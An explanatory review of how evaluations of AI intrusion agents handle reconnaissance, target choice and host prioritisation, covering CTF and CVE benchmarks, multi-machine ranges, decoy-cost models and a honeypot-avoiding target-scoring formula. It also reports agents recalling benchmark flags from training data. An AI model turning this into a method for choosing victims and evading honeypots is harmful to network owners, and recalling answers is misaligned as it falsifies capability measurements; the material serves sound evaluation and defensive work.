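# Reconnaissance and target choice in evaluations of AI intrusion agents

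## What finding and choosing a target involves

An AI intrusion agent is a language model that tries to break into computer systems by running commands. It works in a loop, reading the current state, picking an action, carrying it out, and reasoning over the result before picking the next one. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, use that loop to distinguish an agent from a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and budget, and some harnesses also set the order of work.

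Companies, universities and government institutes test AI intrusion agents to learn how much of an attack they could carry out without help. In most of these tests, the agent is told which system to attack. A real intruder starts with no address and perhaps no victim in mind, so a high score on such a test is little evidence of how well an agent would do without a given target.

### One network, two prompts

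In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges, which are isolated networks for practising or testing attacks, each with roughly 20 machines. They ran agents on the same ranges with prompts that varied in detail.

Their most detailed prompt contains a map of the network and a list of weak points. The list in their printed example includes a reporting application, its version number, its address, and the catalogue number of a flaw that lets an outsider bypass the login and run commands. The best-known catalogue of this kind is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and security people call any flaw listed in it "a CVE". The sparsest prompt contains only the address of one or two entry points, with nothing about what lies behind them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a similar starting position, giving the attacking agent the address or subnet of the entry point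 but no map of the interior and no passwords for it.

An agent with the detailed prompt has very little left to find out about the reporting application. It already knows that the machine exists, which program and version it runs, and that this version has a flaw. Because the prompt lists the flaw as a weak point, the agent also doesn't have to judge whether it is worth pursuing. It still has to make the attack work and use it to get deeper into the network, which can be hard but is a different task from searching.

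Judging which machines are promising matters more when many lead nowhere, as most do in these ranges. Of the 156 machines in the eight networks, 43 lie on the routes that the designers intended. The other 113 are decoys, meaning machines on no path to the goal. In one range, only 3 of the 18 machines are useful. Some ranges also contain honeypots, which are decoys that a defender watches, so touching one reveals the attacker. Each range spans three to seven subnets of 256 addresses, so an agent without the map has to find about 20 machines among 768 to 1,792 addresses.

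In the sparse prompt, Liu and colleagues tell the agent that every action is authorised, that it can reach the deeper machines only through ones it has already taken, and that the scoring favours many machines over full control of one. They also advise it against spending equal effort on decoy entries. From this the agent can infer, before its first command, that the network is worth attacking, that it has a way in and contains decoys, and roughly how to divide its time. The agent still chooses among machines, but the network is chosen for it, and part of its policy for choosing machines comes from the prompt.

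### The decisions in order

Target selection means deciding which organisation to attack, and why. It starts from a goal, such as money or a rival's designs, and relies mostly on non-technical information, including what an organisation does, what it holds and whom it deals with. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. Its entry *Gather Victim Org Information* lists the names of divisions, the roles of key employees and business relationships among the details intruders collect. The entry records that the Lazarus Group gathered such details in Operation Dream Job to identify specific targets, and that another group, Nimbus Manticore, gathered them to make sure its victims worked in software or aviation.

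If an agent chooses the wrong target, the rest of its work is wasted. It can break into a company without error even though the company has nothing its operator wants. In a test, the equivalent mistake is attacking a system outside the scope, the set of systems the agent may attack. An evaluator who looks only at the final result can miss this mistake because, as Nie and colleagues point out, task success does not show whether an agent stayed within scope.

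Many attackers choose their victims opportunistically, often by coincidence, according to Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?*, a section of a book on security strategy. Someone who already has a working attack on one product can scan the internet for that product and attack whoever runs it, with no other reason for choosing them.

In external reconnaissance, an attacker works out which systems an organisation has, which of them an outsider can reach, and what software they run. The attacker collects address blocks, domain names, certificates, software versions and staff email addresses. MITRE distinguishes active scanning, in which the attacker sends traffic to the victim's machines, from methods that involve no direct contact, such as searching public databases of earlier internet scans. Active scanning leaves traces in logs. Methods without direct contact are harder to notice, but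 the information they produce can be out of date.

An attacker that does poor reconnaissance usually misses a possible route, and skill at exploiting flaws does not help with a route it has not found. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this inside single web applications by asking agents to find flaws given only the site's address. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. The agents mostly stayed on surface pages and common routes.

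Discovery inside the network begins at the foothold, the first machine that the attacker controls. From there the attacker can reach subnets that were invisible from outside, and the machine itself may hold account names, shared folders or saved passwords. Discovery therefore involves both scanning again from the new position and reading what is stored on the machine, and agents can do the scanning but neglect the reading. One of the *AgentCyberRange* networks has a route that starts at a company wiki. Passwords stored in the wiki give access to the firm's code repository, and the code there exposes a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki but failed to search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route.

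Host prioritisation means deciding which of the discovered systems to work on, and in what order. According to Liu and colleagues, an experienced tester ranks machines by the services they expose, by credentials, and by what each machine is likely to lead to. The agents they tested often lacked this ability and spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. The agents had 500 steps per range, so in the range where 15 of the 18 machines were decoys, an agent that divided its steps evenly would spend more than 400 of them on decoys. In a monitored network, some of those steps would also hit a honeypot.

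Prioritisation is hard to grade because the right order in which to attack machines depends on the goal. The *AgentCyberRange* score counts compromised machines, so an easy machine is worth as much as an important one. Other tests plant a flag, a secret string whose recovery proves success. If the only flag is on one server, the other machines matter only as steps towards it, and the same is true for a spy who wants one archive. An agent that attacks whatever is easiest would therefore look sensible when the score is a count of machines, but aimless when there is only one flag to find.

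Finally, the agent has to decide when to give up on a host. It needs to track what it has tried, how much of its budget remains and which other targets are left, and it needs some idea of what a failure means. The last is difficult because a failed attack on a vulnerable machine looks much like a failed attack on one that isn't vulnerable. In one *AgentCyberRange* network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message-queue service with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, and failed. In another run on the same network, it wrote its own attack and took control of the machine, so giving up after the Metasploit failure would have been a mistake. But that network also has 16 decoys, and an agent that was as persistent with each of them would have little budget left for anything else.

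The agent repeats these decisions each time it takes control of another machine. The new round of discovery changes how it ranks the machines already on its list and may make one it had abandoned worth pursuing again.

### Where standard descriptions of an attack place these steps

Two descriptions of how intrusions unfold dominate the field, and evaluators of AI agents borrow from both. The older is the kill chain, developed by three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE's ATT&CK is more detailed, and sorts behaviour into tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, ways of reaching those goals.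 *Updates* (MITRE, 2026) lists version 20, released on 13 October 2026, as current, with 15 tactics for enterprise networks.

| Decision | Kill chain | ATT&CK, version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Part of reconnaissance | No tactic of its own |
| External reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Discovery inside the network | No stage of its own | Discovery |
| Host prioritisation | No stage of its own | A use of what reconnaissance and discovery turn up |
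| Giving up on a host | No stage of its own | A use of what discovery turns up |

Hutchins and colleagues define reconnaissance as "research, identification and selection of targets", so their kill chain puts choosing a victim in the same stage as collecting email addresses from conference websites. They adapted the chain from American military targeting doctrine, which also begins with finding targets suitable for engagement. They were writing for defenders, which probably explains why they combined the two activities. A company can look for odd visits to its website, but it cannot watch strangers decide whether to attack it. The chain also combines moving between machines inside the network with stealing data, in a single stage called "actions on objectives".

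ATT&CK corrects the second omission with its Discovery tactic, which collects the techniques intruders use to learn about a system and its internal network and to orient themselves "before deciding how to act". MITRE's *PRE Matrix* sets out activity outside the victim's environment. It has only two columns, Reconnaissance, which covers gathering information for planning, and Resource Development, so choosing the victim has no column of its own.

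MITRE once kept a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, of what attackers do before a break-in. According to Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK™*, it had fifteen tactics, including Target Selection, the process of "narrowing down from strategic goals to a specific target", and two for setting the priorities that come before that choice. MITRE's *Archived Changelog* records that the organisation deprecated PRE-ATT&CK on 27 October 2020 and moved it into two tactics of the main catalogue, ATT&CK. Version 20 of ATT&CK adds techniques that involve AI but does not bring back Target Selection as a tactic.

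ATT&CK mentions prioritising and giving up only when it describes how intruders use information. MITRE notes that the results of reconnaissance can help an intruder "scope and prioritize post-compromise objectives". Several entries under Discovery add that an intruder may use the findings to decide whether to infect a machine fully. In one of these entries, the choice of victim comes after the break-in rather than before it. Some malware checks a machine's language to guess the country, and its operators may use the result to avoid victims who would attract particular law-enforcement agencies.

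Evaluators who organise their tests by these frameworks can end up with the same gaps. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, based Google DeepMind's scheme on both frameworks. They call reconnaissance under-researched and criticise common tests for offering a single target when real attackers face complex enterprise networks. Yet they report open-source research, the prioritisation of artifacts and network reconnaissance under one heading, with a single success rate. An agent could raise that rate by getting better at scanning without getting better at choosing what to attack.

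Even with separate headings, a test measures a decision only if the prompt leaves that decision open and the environment contains a wrong answer. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing benchmarks, arguing that when a target has only one relevant flaw or one narrow path, the test cannot show whether an agent would weigh alternatives. For example, an agent that finds the only server on a network has not prioritised anything. Similarly, a successful break-in during a real intrusion, such as the 2025 espionage campaign that involved an AI agent, does not show whether a human or the agent picked the victim. The questions to answer are therefore which of these decisions any test has measured, and which of them humans made in the attacks reported so far.

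## Tests that name the target

The most widely used tests of AI hacking agents settle most of these decisions before the agent starts. Many use tasks from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which hackers race to recover flags from deliberately flawed programs. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four such competitions, and *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 from New York University's annual competition. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds 40 web applications, each with a real, published flaw of critical severity.

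A fourth set comes from XBOW, a company that automates penetration testing, the practice of breaking into systems with permission to find their flaws. XBOW had several penetration-testing firms write 104 new web tasks so it could compare its technology's exploitation skills with those of human testers (de Moor, 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*). Waisman (2024) announced the tasks' public release that November in *XBOW validation benchmarks*.

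### What the prompts give away

| Benchmark | Where to attack | What counts as success | What the agent learns about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A named server and port, if the task has a server | Submitting the flag | Often the source code that contains it |
| NYU CTF Bench | A named server and port, if the task has a server | Submitting the flag | Its category, a description and any files |
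| CVE-Bench | One address and port, with all others forbidden | Any one of eight attacks | Nothing, or the published description, depending on the version |
| XBOW set | One self-contained web application | Capturing the flag | That there is one to find |

One Cybench task involves a website with a two-step login. The prompt names the server and port and lists the eight files the agent receives, including the site's source code. One file contains the username and password, and another contains a bug that lets a visitor get past the one-time code. The agent can read all of this before it sends any traffic to the live server, which holds the real flag.

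Some of the NYU prompts also hint at the flaw. A challenge called "puffin" belongs to the category "pwn", hackers' slang for exploiting compiled programs, and its description reads "Huff, puff, and blow that buffer over". An agent that knows about buffer overflows has little left to diagnose. The prompt also gives the challenge's point value, 75 on a scale from 1 to 500. Harder challenges have higher values, so the agent learns roughly how much work to expect.

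In the "zero-day" version of CVE-Bench, the agent gets the target's address and has to find a flaw. In the "one-day" version, it also gets the description of the flaw from the US government's vulnerability database. For one application, that description includes the version number, the cause of the flaw and the part of the site where the attack works. Both versions confine the agent to one port on one machine. Zhu and colleagues list scanning other ports as a common failure, because the prompt already names the right one. A real intruder would normally scan ports early on, but in this test scanning uses up some of the agent's 30 turns.

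The agent still has to search inside the application. On a payroll system, one agent logged in as administrator through a flaw in the login form, although the flaw Zhu and colleagues intended was on a different page. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that too little exploration was the main problem in 55–80% of the unsuccessful CVE-Bench cases. A test that names a single target can therefore measure some discovery, but only within that system.

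### How the scores have aged

The original scores are now out of date. Without extra guidance, the agents that Zhang and colleagues ran solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken a human team almost 25 hours. GPT-4, the best model that Shao and colleagues tested, solved fewer than 10% of the challenges in each category. On CVE-Bench, agents running GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws.

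Scores on the two web benchmarks have since risen considerably. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a February 2026 result of 90% on CVE-Bench for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. That run used version 1.0 of the benchmark, and a later audit found validity problems in the benchmark's original design. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured scores on the XBOW set of 27–39% for five existing agents running GPT-4o and 91% for their own agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The vendor Penetrify claims in *104 real pentests. Black-box. Benchmarked* that its product solved all 104 tasks without seeing the source code.

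Some of the improvement on old tasks may come from memorization. He and colleagues describe a study that ran the same agent on a fixed set of CTF tasks and in live competitions, and found 71 cases in which agents had recalled flags from their training data. XBOW's tasks were new when the firms wrote them, but they have been public since November 2024, so newer models could have seen them in training. Even so, it would be wrong to say that agents mostly fail to exploit named web applications.

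### The presumption of guilt

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *PACEbench* that CTF tests rest on a "presumption of guilt". The evaluator points the agent at a machine known to be vulnerable, so the agent never has to consider that the machine might be secure. Deng and colleagues argue similarly that CTF designers make sure each task has a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw.

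Naming a target that is known to be vulnerable changes what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose that one machine in ten is vulnerable, and that each serious attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeds half the time. After three failures, the chance that a particular machine is vulnerable drops from 10% to about 1.4%, so a sensible attacker moves on. In a CTF task, the chance starts at 100% and stays there however often the agent fails. The agent also has no other target to use its budget on, so it always makes sense to keep trying.

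In the NYU tests, Shao and colleagues gave their agents a tool for abandoning a challenge. They had checked by hand that all 200 challenges were solvable, so giving up was always a mistake and counted as a failure. It accounted for 38% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of Claude 3's. On a network where most machines are secure, giving up on a target might be good judgement, but an evaluator could not learn that from these scores. CVE-Bench's zero-day prompt forbids giving up, instructing the agent "Do not stop until" one of the eight attacks has worked.

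The presumption may also shape the agents. Developers increasingly use CTF tasks for training as well as testing, as He and colleagues document, and reward the agent when it captures a flag. An agent that trains only on solvable tasks gets no practice at recognising an unsolvable one, which probably makes it worse at deciding when to leave a machine alone.

Some evidence suggests that agents lack this judgement. Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed attempts and attributed 58% of the failures to poor planning or losing track of progress, rather than to missing tools or knowledge. Some agents committed too early to one line of attack, while others kept gathering information and never acted on it. They attribute these failures to the agents' inability to judge how hard a task is while working on it. When they added a mechanism for estimating difficulty, the rate of planning failures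 fell to 27%. The points in an NYU prompt give the agent a rough estimate of difficulty without its having to make one.

The kind of failure also depended on the test. On the XBOW tasks, which usually take one to three steps, better tools fixed 68% of the failures. On GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agents had. That fits the objection, because agents on GOAD have several machines to consider. But a successful attack there also takes five to ten steps, which gives an agent more chances to lose track of its progress. The choice of machine alone therefore can't explain the gap.

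### Why evaluators fix the target anyway

Evaluators name the target mainly to isolate one skill. Rodriguez and colleagues kept their exploitation tasks to a single service or machine "to precisely measure core exploitation abilities". When an agent fails on a large network, the final result does not show whether it missed the vulnerable machine, chose the wrong one or botched the attack.

A fixed target also keeps an early failure from hiding what the agent can do in later steps. Cybench goes further by splitting tasks into questions that the agent answers in order. In the two-step login task, GPT-4o failed to name the file containing the bug in the one-time code. The next question happened to mention that file. GPT-4o answered that question, worked out how to use the bug and captured the flag, whereas an all-or-nothing test might have recorded only a failure.

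Agents can score much higher when they are tested on one step of a task than when they have to complete all of it. He et al. cite a benchmark called CyberGym-E2E, in which agents have to find a flaw in a program, prove that it is real and then repair it. Agents completed the whole sequence 7.6% of the time, but when they only had to write the repair, they succeeded 82.3% of the time. Judging them by the first figure alone would badly underestimate their ability to repair flaws.

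Fixed targets also take less work to set up and score. Checking a flag takes one line of code, and a benchmark can include hundreds of small tasks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of work for each flaw they reproduced. Networks of several machines take more work to build and maintain, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*. Benchmarks that use such networks also tend to have few tasks. He and colleagues found success rates on them so low that it was hard to tell good agents from bad ones, though this problem shrinks as agents improve.

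These are good reasons to run single-target tests, but they don't justify treating the scores as forecasts of whole attacks. When agents exploited 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, an evaluator could argue that an agent unable to break into a named target was not much of a threat without one. Even then, a real attacker could pick an easier target than the evaluator did, much as the agent on the payroll system found an easier way in. With scores around 90%, evaluators can no longer make that argument, but the high scores don't show that an agent could manage without a named target either.

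### Google DeepMind's coverage study

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues tried to work out which parts of an attack existing tests were missing. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat-intelligence group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. From these and other incident records they chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

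- phishing, which tricks people into handing over access
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops responding
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

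Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that used at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the resources a colleague of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the attacks. Only weaponization, which covers preparing the malicious payload, was a bottleneck more often, in nine. The experts worked from descriptions of attacks whose victims were already known, so their estimates include the resources needed to study a victim but probably not those needed to choose one.

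To test these bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that writes such tests. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and solved 11 of the 50. The results by skill were as follows.

| Skill | What it covered | Success rate | Implied count |
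|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | Open-source research, prioritising artifacts, network reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Developing exploits, dealing with protections | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |
| Malware development | Attack programs and supporting malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Operational security | Avoiding detection and attribution, adapting | 40% | 6 of 15 |

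The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages that Rodriguez and colleagues published. If each challenge belongs to one skill, these are the only counts that match all four percentages and add up to 11 solved out of 50.

By those counts, the reconnaissance figure comes from a single solved challenge. The model also solved only one exploitation challenge, so its better figure for reconnaissance shows very little. The reconnaissance figure also doesn't show which of the three activities in that category the model managed. None of the three is target selection, because each challenge came with a goal and a description of the environment.

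Thirty commands is also a small budget for exploring a network, compared with the 500 steps per range that agents had in *AgentCyberRange*. The model has long been superseded; Peng and colleagues were already testing Gemini 3.1 Pro by April 2026. The study's cost estimates, which suggest that reconnaissance takes up a substantial part of many serious attacks, are now more useful than its scores.

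### How many benchmarks use more than one machine

Two surveys from 2026 show that single-target tests are still common. One, by He and colleagues, covers 81 papers that appeared up to June 2026, 19 of which introduced benchmarks. It lists eight sets of CTF tasks, six sets of tasks built around known vulnerabilities, and five benchmarks that it calls "full-scope". That label covers tests with several stages as well as tests with several machines, and the survey describes multi-machine networks for only one of the five, *PACEbench*.

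Another of the five, PentestEval, divides an attack into six stages and grades each separately. Agents averaged 0.41 across the stages but only about 0.25 on deciding which attack to try, tied with writing the exploit for the lowest score. A test can therefore isolate a decision, as CTF tasks isolate exploitation, if its designers give the agent options to rank. In PentestEval those options are attacks, though, so testing how agents choose among machines would need a different test.

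Peng and colleagues use finer categories and reach a similar result. Of the 21 entries in their table, three are networks of several machines that an agent has to attack in stages:

- Incalmo, with ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each
- GOAD
- the five *PACEbench* tasks in which one machine leads to the next

This count is slightly low because Peng and colleagues classify the rest of *PACEbench* as exploitation of known flaws, although seven of those tasks also involve several machines. Neither survey includes *AgentCyberRange*, but adding it would still leave single-target tests in a large majority.

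Researchers also have a reason to keep using tests that name the target. *PentestChain*, a September 2026 paper on a low-cost testing agent, notes that the field has settled on a small group of standard tests, including Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, and that reviewers at leading venues increasingly expect results on them. A team that builds its own network gets a more realistic test but has no scores from other teams to compare its results with.

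A test can include several machines without testing whether an agent can choose between them. Deng and colleagues scored agents on GOAD by how many of its five machines they took over. Since every machine counted, an agent could attack them in a poor order but could not pick a worthless target.

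## A simple model of what searching adds to the difficulty

To estimate how often an agent would succeed without a named target, an evaluator has to multiply its single-target score by the chances of the two earlier steps:

P(success) = P(finding the host) × P(choosing it, once found) × P(exploiting it, once chosen)

Suppose an agent finds the one useful machine on a network 70% of the time, chooses to attack it in half of those cases, and breaks in 80% of the time when it does. The agent then succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 28% of its runs, but it would score 80% on a test that named the machine. With these invented numbers, perfect exploitation would raise the overall success rate to only 35%, while perfect target choice would raise it to 56%.

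### Problems with measuring the steps separately

The formula is exact if the evaluator measures each step only in runs where the agent has completed the step before. But evaluators usually measure exploitation on machines they chose, and an agent left alone may choose differently. Suppose a network has two useful machines, and the agent can break into one 95% of the time and the other 65% of the time. A single-target test that covers both equally would give an average of 80%. An agent that can tell which machine is easier will mostly attack that one, so its last factor is closer to 95% and its overall rate is about 33% rather than 28%. If it instead attacks the harder machine because that machine has a severe-looking flaw, its overall rate falls to about 23%.

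The steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent can complete both steps on half of all networks and neither on the rest. Separate tests of finding and exploiting would each give a 50% success rate, and multiplying them would give 25% for the whole task, but the actual rate is 50%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to show that average success rates at each step cannot provide an upper bound on the risk of a whole task. Their own guarantees hold only if an agent does no better from positions it reaches itself than from those the evaluator prepared, and tests from prepared positions cannot check that.

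In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the product of agents' step-by-step success rates with their success rate in 100 complete runs. The agents ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo and attempted ten multi-step tasks, mostly general reasoning and coding problems. When a run counted only if the agent completed every step in the prescribed order, the product was accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the product was too low because the agents had found routes that the prescribed steps left out. For seven tasks, the true rate lay outside the product's 97.5% confidence interval. None of these tasks involved hacking, but the same thing could happen on a network. For example, an agent might find a password that opens the target before it has scanned for anything.

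The formula also describes a single pass, but a real intruder can try again. If the agent in the first example starts from scratch three times, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 28% to 63%. If it keeps its progress and gets three tries at each step, the chance is 84%, assuming that every try is independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how keeping progress weakens the safety claims an evaluator can make. Suppose an evaluator tests four steps ten times each and every test fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. After a failed attack, an intruder usually keeps much of what it has learned, including its list of machines, unless a defender detects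 the intruder and removes it.

### What dead ends cost

Retries use up budget, and so do attacks on machines that lead nowhere. A simple model gives a baseline for how many of these dead ends the agent attacks. Suppose a network has N hosts, of which K are useful, and the agent works through them in random order, attacking each until it breaks in or gives up. The useful hosts divide the order into K + 1 gaps, including one before the first and one after the last. Each dead end is equally likely to fall into any gap, so each gap contains an average of (N − K)/(K + 1) dead ends. The agent therefore attacks that many on average before its first useful host, and K(N − K)/(K + 1) before its last, which comes after K gaps.

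The first *AgentCyberRange* network that Liu and colleagues built has 21 hosts, 5 of them useful. An agent that tries the hosts in random order meets an average of 2.7 dead ends before the first useful host and 13.3 before the last. If each dead end takes 30 steps, finding all five useful hosts wastes an average of 400 steps. Out of a budget of 500, that leaves 100 steps for the attacks that work, or 20 per useful host. There is a 5 in 21 chance that a useful host comes last, in which case the agent goes through all 16 dead ends and wastes 480 steps.

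The next table varies the number of useful hosts while keeping the total at 21 and the cost at 30 steps per dead end.

| Useful hosts out of 21 | Dead ends before the first | Steps wasted | Dead ends before the last | Steps wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 10 | 300 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 | 13.5 | 405 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 80 | 13.3 | 400 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

An attacker who needs only one useful machine, and can use any of them, gains a lot when there are more. An attacker who needs all of them gains very little, and an attacker who needs a particular machine is always in the first row.

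Security researchers have used similar calculations. *Effectiveness of Port Hopping as a Moving Target Defense* treats an attacker's probes as draws from an urn to work out how well constantly changing a service's port number hides it. The attacker's chance of success depends on the number of ports, probes and vulnerable services, and on how often the port changes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each dead end takes 30 steps. At 3 steps per dead end, an agent would waste only 40 steps finding all five useful hosts. Deng and colleagues use the same two numbers to illustrate their finding that agents judge difficulty poorly and cannot tell a 3-step path from a 30-step one. Committing too early accounted for 16% of the failures they analysed. Dead ends also slow people down. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, summarises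 a series of experiments in which decoys slowed and confused experienced red teamers, professionals who attack networks to test them.

How much the waste matters also depends on the budget. With 5,000 steps instead of 500, an agent that wasted the same 400 would still have 4,600 left. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that capping the budget leads evaluations to miss a good deal of agents' ability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes). AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores over a range of budgets. On a network full of decoys, such a curve would help distinguish an agent that cannot exploit the useful machines from one that ran out of budget before reaching them.

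### Where the random order goes wrong

Real networks differ from this model in at least two ways. First, hosts become reachable in stages, so an agent cannot choose freely among all 21 from the start. This can reduce the number of steps wasted on dead ends. Suppose there are five stages, each with one useful machine that opens the next. On average, the agent tries half of the dead ends in each stage before it finds the useful machine, or 8 of the 16 in total, however they are spread. It avoids the rest only if it moves on as soon as the next stage opens, and a single machine that it fails to exploit can block everything behind it.

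Second, agents don't choose at random. They can see what services a machine runs and may have found a password for it, so the order in which they try machines should be better than chance. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an agent, running a small model with 9.7 billion parameters, that attacked a mock records service. One of the service's pages leaked a real access key. In two sessions the agent found the key and exported the records in six requests, without touching any of the decoys placed beside that route. It already had a route that worked, so it had no reason to explore.

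The result changed when Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one. An even smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions and lost its access to the service. The instructions had told it about the page with the key, so this was not a test of searching, but it suggests that the position of decoys matters as well as their number. An agent can try a decoy on the obvious route more often than it would if it searched in random order, and the formula would then underestimate the waste.

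### Choosing targets on a budget

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied target choice under a limited budget. Their pool of 20 hosts contained 8 honeypots and 12 genuine machines with known flaws. The attacker was an agent running o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, with a budget of $1 to $5 for using the model. It had to break into as many genuine machines as possible before the money ran out.

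A formula chose the next host. In simplified notation, it was:

score = b × V − (1 − b) × L − μ × spent

Here b is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the host is to be genuine, though Xie and colleagues caution that it is not a true probability. V is the standard severity score of the host's known flaw, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. L is the expected loss from attacking a honeypot, which they set at 0.438 from an earlier measurement. The last term subtracts the money already spent on the host, multiplied by a factor μ that starts at 10 and rises when the agent spends too fast.

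A host with the maximum severity of 1.0 but only an even chance of being genuine scores 0.5 − 0.219 = 0.281. A host with a severity of 0.7 that is 90% likely to be genuine scores 0.63 − 0.044 = 0.586, so the agent attacks it first. If the agent spends five cents there without success, the last term subtracts 0.5 and the score drops to 0.086. The agent then moves to the other host, so the formula covers when to give up on a host as well as which one to choose.

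Xie and colleagues compared this policy with choosing hosts at random and with giving every host an equal share of the budget. The table shows how many genuine machines the agent broke into, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Scoring policy | Equal shares | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
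| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

At $1 the agent could barely afford one successful attack, so the order made no difference. At $5 the policy did best, but there were only three runs, and the averages correspond to totals of 11, 9 and 7 machines. The agent was also close to its limit, because it could break into only 4 of the 12 genuine machines under any policy.

Because of that limit, only 4 of the 20 hosts in the pool were useful to this agent, and half of the other 16 were genuine machines that it couldn't exploit. The agent spent only about $0.20 of the $5 on honeypots under all three policies. The scoring policy saved just two to five cents on them compared with the alternatives, far too little to explain the extra break-ins. Most of its advantage probably came from dividing money better among the genuine machines.

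Removing parts of the policy supports the same conclusion. Without the term for money already spent, the average at $5 fell from 3.66 machines to 0.33, because nothing lowered the score of a host where the attack was going badly, and the agent kept returning to it. Without the screening for honeypots before an attack, the average fell only to 3.33, although the money lost on honeypots rose from $0.18 to $0.61. Severity was a poor guide by itself, since ranking hosts by it put fewer than two genuine machines in the first three places, compared with 2.25 for a random order.

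Several features of the design made choosing targets easier than on a real network. Xie and colleagues started with hosts that already looked vulnerable and gave the agent each one's address, services, software versions and known flaws. They estimate that scanning 1,000 machines with no flaws would add only $2 to $3, but that is about half of their largest budget. They also configured the genuine machines and the honeypots to behave differently in a way the policy could detect after breaking in. Its check at that stage identified every honeypot, which is unlikely where defenders have tried to make the two look alike. Because a formula ranked the hosts, the experiment is evidence that a good rule helps an agent, but not of how well a language model would choose without one.

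### Measures that follow from the model

The most direct measure is the share of the budget that an agent spends on dead ends. *Perry* (2025), which presents a framework for testing deception on emulated networks, reports that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed 88–92% of its commands at decoys, depending on the type of deception. The agent stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of the trials with them. A low share can be misleading, though. When Xie and colleagues removed the spending term, their agent wasted nothing on honeypots only because it was stuck on other machines. Evaluators should therefore report the share alongside the number of successes, and count decoys separately from other hosts that the agent can't exploit.

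Comparing the agent's choices with a random order shows whether they are better than luck. On a network where every host is reachable from the start, the formulas give the expected number of dead ends for a random order. Where hosts open up in stages, an evaluator can run the same agent with a program that picks its next target at random from those within reach. Either way, the comparison needs many runs, because one quick success could easily be luck. With 5 useful hosts out of 21, a random order reaches one of them within two picks 43% of the time.

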